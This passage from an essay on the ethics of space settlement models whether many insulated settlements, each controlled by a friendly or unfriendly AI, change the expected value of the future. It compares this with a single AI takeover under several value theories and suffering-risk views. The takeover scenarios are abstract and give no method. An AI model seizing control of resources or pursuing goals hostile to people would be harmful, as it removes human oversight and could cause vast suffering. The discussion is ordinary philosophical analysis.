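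The figures would change if having more settlements made a takeover less likely. Suppose that ten settlements halved *s*, from 0.6 to 0.3. The expected value would stay the same under insulation, but it would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 if the alternative to a singleton were ruin. Preventing a singleton is therefore worthwhile only if the alternative is better.

### Whether half the resources are worth half as much

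In all these results, value is proportional to resources, so two friendly galaxies are worth twice as much as one. This fits a *total view*, on which a world's value is the sum of the value of the lives in it, since more resources support proportionately more good lives.

But many people would value half the universe at much more than half of what they'd value the whole. A simple way to represent these *diminishing returns* is to let the value be the square root of the share that friendly AIs control. Half the resources are then worth about 0.71 times as much as all of them, and a tenth about 0.32 times as much.

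With one settlement, the expected value is still 0.5. With two insulated settlements, there is a 25 per cent chance that both AIs are friendly and a 50 per cent chance that exactly one is, so the expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.60

With ten settlements, the expected value is about 0.70, and it never goes above 0.71 however many there are. Most of the benefit comes from the first few. Dispersal works like insurance because it replaces a gamble on everything with a near-certainty of getting about half, which is better for anyone who values the first half more than the second.

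Some views go further and make one friendly region about as good as ten. According to *averagism*, which Gottlieb discusses, a world's value depends on the average welfare of everyone in it. If regions under unfriendly AIs are empty, they don't lower the average, so ten insulated settlements raise the expected value from 0.5 to 0.999, leaving aside everyone who lived earlier. The figures are the same for people who care only about preventing extinction.

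In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which of these ways of valuing the future is most plausible. On one view, value is proportional to resources and has no upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Many people find this view fanatical. It implies that a 0.001 per cent chance of a nearly ideal universe, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed utopia in our solar system.

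Setting an upper limit on value avoids that conclusion but may not help the case for dispersal much. If the limit applies to the whole universe, anything humans can add is probably tiny compared with what exists elsewhere, including the lives of any aliens. A curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so value would again be nearly proportional to the resources humans use.

The square root has no upper limit but shows the same effect. Suppose the rest of the universe already contains 100 times as much value as humans could ever create, and the square root applies to the combined total. Half of our resources would then achieve 50.06 per cent of what all of them could. A second insulated settlement would raise the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.5003, instead of 0.60.

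Diminishing returns matter much only if they apply to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems. But counting what exists elsewhere is odd too, because the case for a second settlement would then depend on how many happy aliens live in galaxies we will never see.

### Maximising the chance of an acceptable future

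Under Bostrom's *maxipok* rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi object in *Beyond existential risk* (2026) that the rule assumes most possible futures are either nearly worthless or nearly ideal.

If one AI takes over, that assumption is correct, because the future is worth either 0 or 1. But with ten insulated settlements, friendly AIs have an 89 per cent chance of controlling between three and seven, so most futures are middling in value. The choice that follows from the rule then depends on how good a future must be to count as "OK".

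| What counts as OK | Chance with one settlement | Chance with ten insulated settlements |
|---|---|---|
| At least one-tenth of the resources under friendly AIs | 50% | 99.9% |
| At least half | 50% | 62% |
| At least nine-tenths | 50% | 1% |

Maxipok could therefore make dispersal look very good or very bad, even though the expected value on a total view is 0.5 in every case. Bostrom suggested that many civilisations that start out good enough might become nearly ideal over time. That would improve the friendly regions, but not the regions that unfriendly AIs already held.

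MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts. If *P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, and *P*′ and *K*′ are the same quantities after the action, then

change in expected value = (*P*′ − *P*)*K* + *P*′(*K*′ − *K*)

The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of making the surviving futures better. Suppose a catastrophe means losing every region. Going from one settlement to ten insulated ones raises *P* from 0.5 to 0.999 but lowers *K* from 1 to about 0.5. The first term is +0.499 and the second is −0.499, so they cancel and expected value stays the same. An estimate based only on the chance of catastrophe would leave out the second term and overstate the benefit of dispersal.

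Under the same formula, a singleton can also lower expected value. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but permanently make the future 5 per cent worse by reducing diversity and increasing control over citizens. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, the change in expected value is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the government because it reduces the risk of extinction.

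### When unfriendly regions are worse than empty

An unfriendly AI might fill its region with suffering instead of leaving it lifeless. Brian Tomasik argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could do this. He thinks that if it were generally intelligent, it would want to do science, which might include experiments on conscious creatures. It might also run programs that can feel pain, because they are useful for learning.

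Suppose an unfriendly region is worth −*h* times its share, instead of 0. The expected value under either takeover or insulation is then

*p* − (1 − *p*)*h*

The expected value still doesn't depend on the number of settlements. If *h* is 1 and *p* is 0.5, it is 0 whether there is one settlement or a thousand. But the chance that at least one region is terrible rises from 50 per cent with one settlement to 99.9 per cent with ten.

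Even if most unfriendly AIs caused no suffering, a large enough number of settlements would probably include a hell. If each settlement had a 1 per cent chance of becoming one, a thousand insulated settlements would have a 99.996 per cent chance of including at least one. Expected suffering would be the same as with a single settlement that had all the resources, because each hell would have only a thousandth of them.

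Whether that near-certainty matters depends on how we weigh suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Happy beings would outnumber unhappy ones ten billion to one, but the organisation still classes this as a catastrophe because there would be so much suffering.

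Gottlieb distinguishes three versions of *negative utilitarianism*, a family of views that give suffering special weight:

- On the strong version, only suffering counts. In the model, with *h* at 1, the expected value is −0.5 for any number of settlements.
- On the weak version, happiness counts too, but suffering counts for more. The expected value is lower than on a view that weighs them equally, but still doesn't depend on the number of settlements.
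- On the threshold version, no amount of happiness can outweigh more than a certain amount of suffering. If one hellish region in ten is enough to cross the threshold, dispersal raises the chance of crossing it from 50 to 99.9 per cent. If it takes six, dispersal lowers the chance to 38 per cent.

*Omelas and Space Colonization* (Tomasik 2013) appeals to an intuition close to a very low threshold. In Ursula Le Guin's story, the happiness of everyone in the city of Omelas depends on one child's misery. Tomasik argues that people who find this bargain repugnant should reconsider their support for settling space, because widespread happiness there would not justify the suffering alongside it. Such suffering would be harder to avoid entirely if space were divided into many independent settlements, since every settlement would have to prevent it.

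### Adding up the good and the bad

The effect of dispersal on expected value depends on whether diminishing returns apply to good things, bad things or both. The table assumes insulation and *p* = 0.5. In the last four rows, an unfriendly region is as bad as a friendly region is good.

| How value depends on resources | One settlement | Two | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, unfriendly regions worth 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
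| Square root, unfriendly regions worth 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Good and bad both proportional | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root for good, proportional for bad | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Proportional for good, square root for bad | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Square root for each, then subtract | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one AI took over everywhere, every row would stay at its figure for one settlement, so the number of settlements wouldn't matter under any of these valuations. The number would be irrelevant under only some of them if settlements were insulated instead.

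MacAskill and Assadi argue that bad things don't have diminishing returns as good things might. They imagine a solar system full of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, even to people who don't think a utopia ten times as large would be ten times as good.

That combination favours dispersal in the table, but it creates a much bigger worry about settling space at all. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If a utopia around one star were close to the best possible future, a universe full of suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future was good. Even a tiny chance of such a universe would outweigh everything else, including any benefit from dividing space into independent regions.

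Views that put a low limit on both good and bad have another problem, which Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate with one bad star system among 10²². Suppose a utopia around a single star reaches more than half the upper limit on good, and a hell of the same size reaches more than half of an equal limit on bad. If the good and the bad are totalled separately and then combined, one hell removes more than half the value of an otherwise perfect universe.

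The same thing happens in the model if one region is enough to reach either limit. Suppose a future gains 1 point if it contains any friendly region and loses 1 point if it contains any unfriendly one. With *p* at 0.6, one settlement has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Ten insulated settlements have an expected value of only about 0.006, because they will almost certainly include at least one of each kind.

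The result is very different if the good and bad are combined before the limit applies. Suppose a future scores 1 if friendly regions outnumber unfriendly ones, −1 if they are outnumbered, and 0 if they tie. With *p* still at 0.6, ten insulated settlements have an expected value of about 0.47. With a thousand, it is almost exactly 1, because friendly regions are practically certain to be the majority. If *p* were 0.4, a thousand settlements would make a bad outcome practically certain.

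On this last view, dispersal magnifies whichever outcome is already more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the view hard to accept because it implies that a tiny change in a nearly even balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

### Dividing space and settling more of it

So far, the total amount of resources has stayed the same, and only its division has changed. But new settlements may also bring more of the universe under the control of some AI or other. If they multiply the resources in use by *R*, the expected value on a proportional view becomes

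*R*[*p* − (1 − *p*)*h*]

Settling more space is then good if the part in square brackets is positive and bad if it is negative. Gottlieb's framework uses two ratios to judge whether the future as a whole has positive expected value. The first is the expected amount of good in the future divided by the expected amount of bad. The second is how much good somebody would require to make up for each unit of bad. The future has positive expected value if the first ratio is higher than the second.

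Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment from David Althaus to help people find their own requirement. In it, they imagine a new world where 100 people suffer terribly and everyone else lives in utopia, and decide how many people would have to live in utopia for the world to be worth creating. Someone who answers 1,000 requires ten happy people for each one who suffers.

MacAskill would give bad things about four to ten times as much weight as good things. If unfriendly regions contained as much suffering as friendly regions contained happiness, a weight of four would justify expansion only if *p* were above 0.8, and a weight of ten only if *p* were above about 0.91. But MacAskill expects suffering to be less common than missed opportunities for happiness, which would lower these thresholds.

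Tomasik thinks it about 70 per cent likely that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented, even if humans kept control. This estimate leaves out happiness, so someone could accept it and still favour settlement. It also leaves out how much suffering would be added or prevented. For example, if settlement had a 70 per cent chance of adding one unit of suffering and a 30 per cent chance of removing ten, it would remove 2.3 units on average.

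Tomasik expects settling space to increase suffering by more than it is likely to reduce it. Settlers might rescue wild animals on other planets, but nobody has found any. People might also spread Earth's animals, many of which die in pain soon after birth, or simulate them on enormous computers. A star's energy could support far more minds in computers than on a living planet, so even if only a small proportion of those minds suffered, their suffering might outweigh all that settlers could relieve.

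Gottlieb is more hopeful. He argues that much suffering is a by-product of getting something else cheaply. Most people who eat meat from factory farms want the taste, and would be happy to get it without harming animals. Raising cattle in space would be impractical, so settlers would have a strong reason to improve meat grown from cells.

This is a good argument about farming, but it doesn't easily extend to Tomasik's main fears. If the most efficient way to train a useful program involves something like pain, the program's owners will have an incentive to use that method until somebody finds a better one. A settlement with no animals could still run billions of such programs.

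Tomasik shares Bostrom's fear that competition will wear away human values unless a singleton forms. He thinks the singleton would also need stable values and designers who care about more than their own gain. In the model, *p* would then be lower under insulation by the time each region reached its final state. Tomasik could therefore expect insulated settlements to do worse than a well-designed singleton, even though the basic model gives them the same expected value.

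Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also argue that control matters, because most of the expected harm plausibly comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents. They add that if humanity dies out, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead, and could do worse.

Tomasik gives an example in which aliens who settled our part of the universe would cause one unit of suffering, and humans would cause half a unit if their values prevailed. If human values have a 50 per cent chance of prevailing, and human settlement would otherwise cause as much suffering as the aliens', the expected suffering from human settlement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 units. Settling first would then reduce expected suffering only if the aliens were more than 75 per cent likely to settle the region otherwise. Tomasik doubts that anyone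 could be that confident, given how little we know about why we see no aliens.

Gottlieb tentatively concludes that people should settle space, though he isn't very confident in his assumptions. Tomasik would prefer that they didn't, but expects somebody to do it anyway. He therefore proposes a bargain in which people who mainly worry about suffering stop opposing settlement, and its supporters agree to stronger safeguards. In the proportional model, a safeguard that halved *h* would halve the expected harm from unfriendly regions, regardless of the number of settlements.
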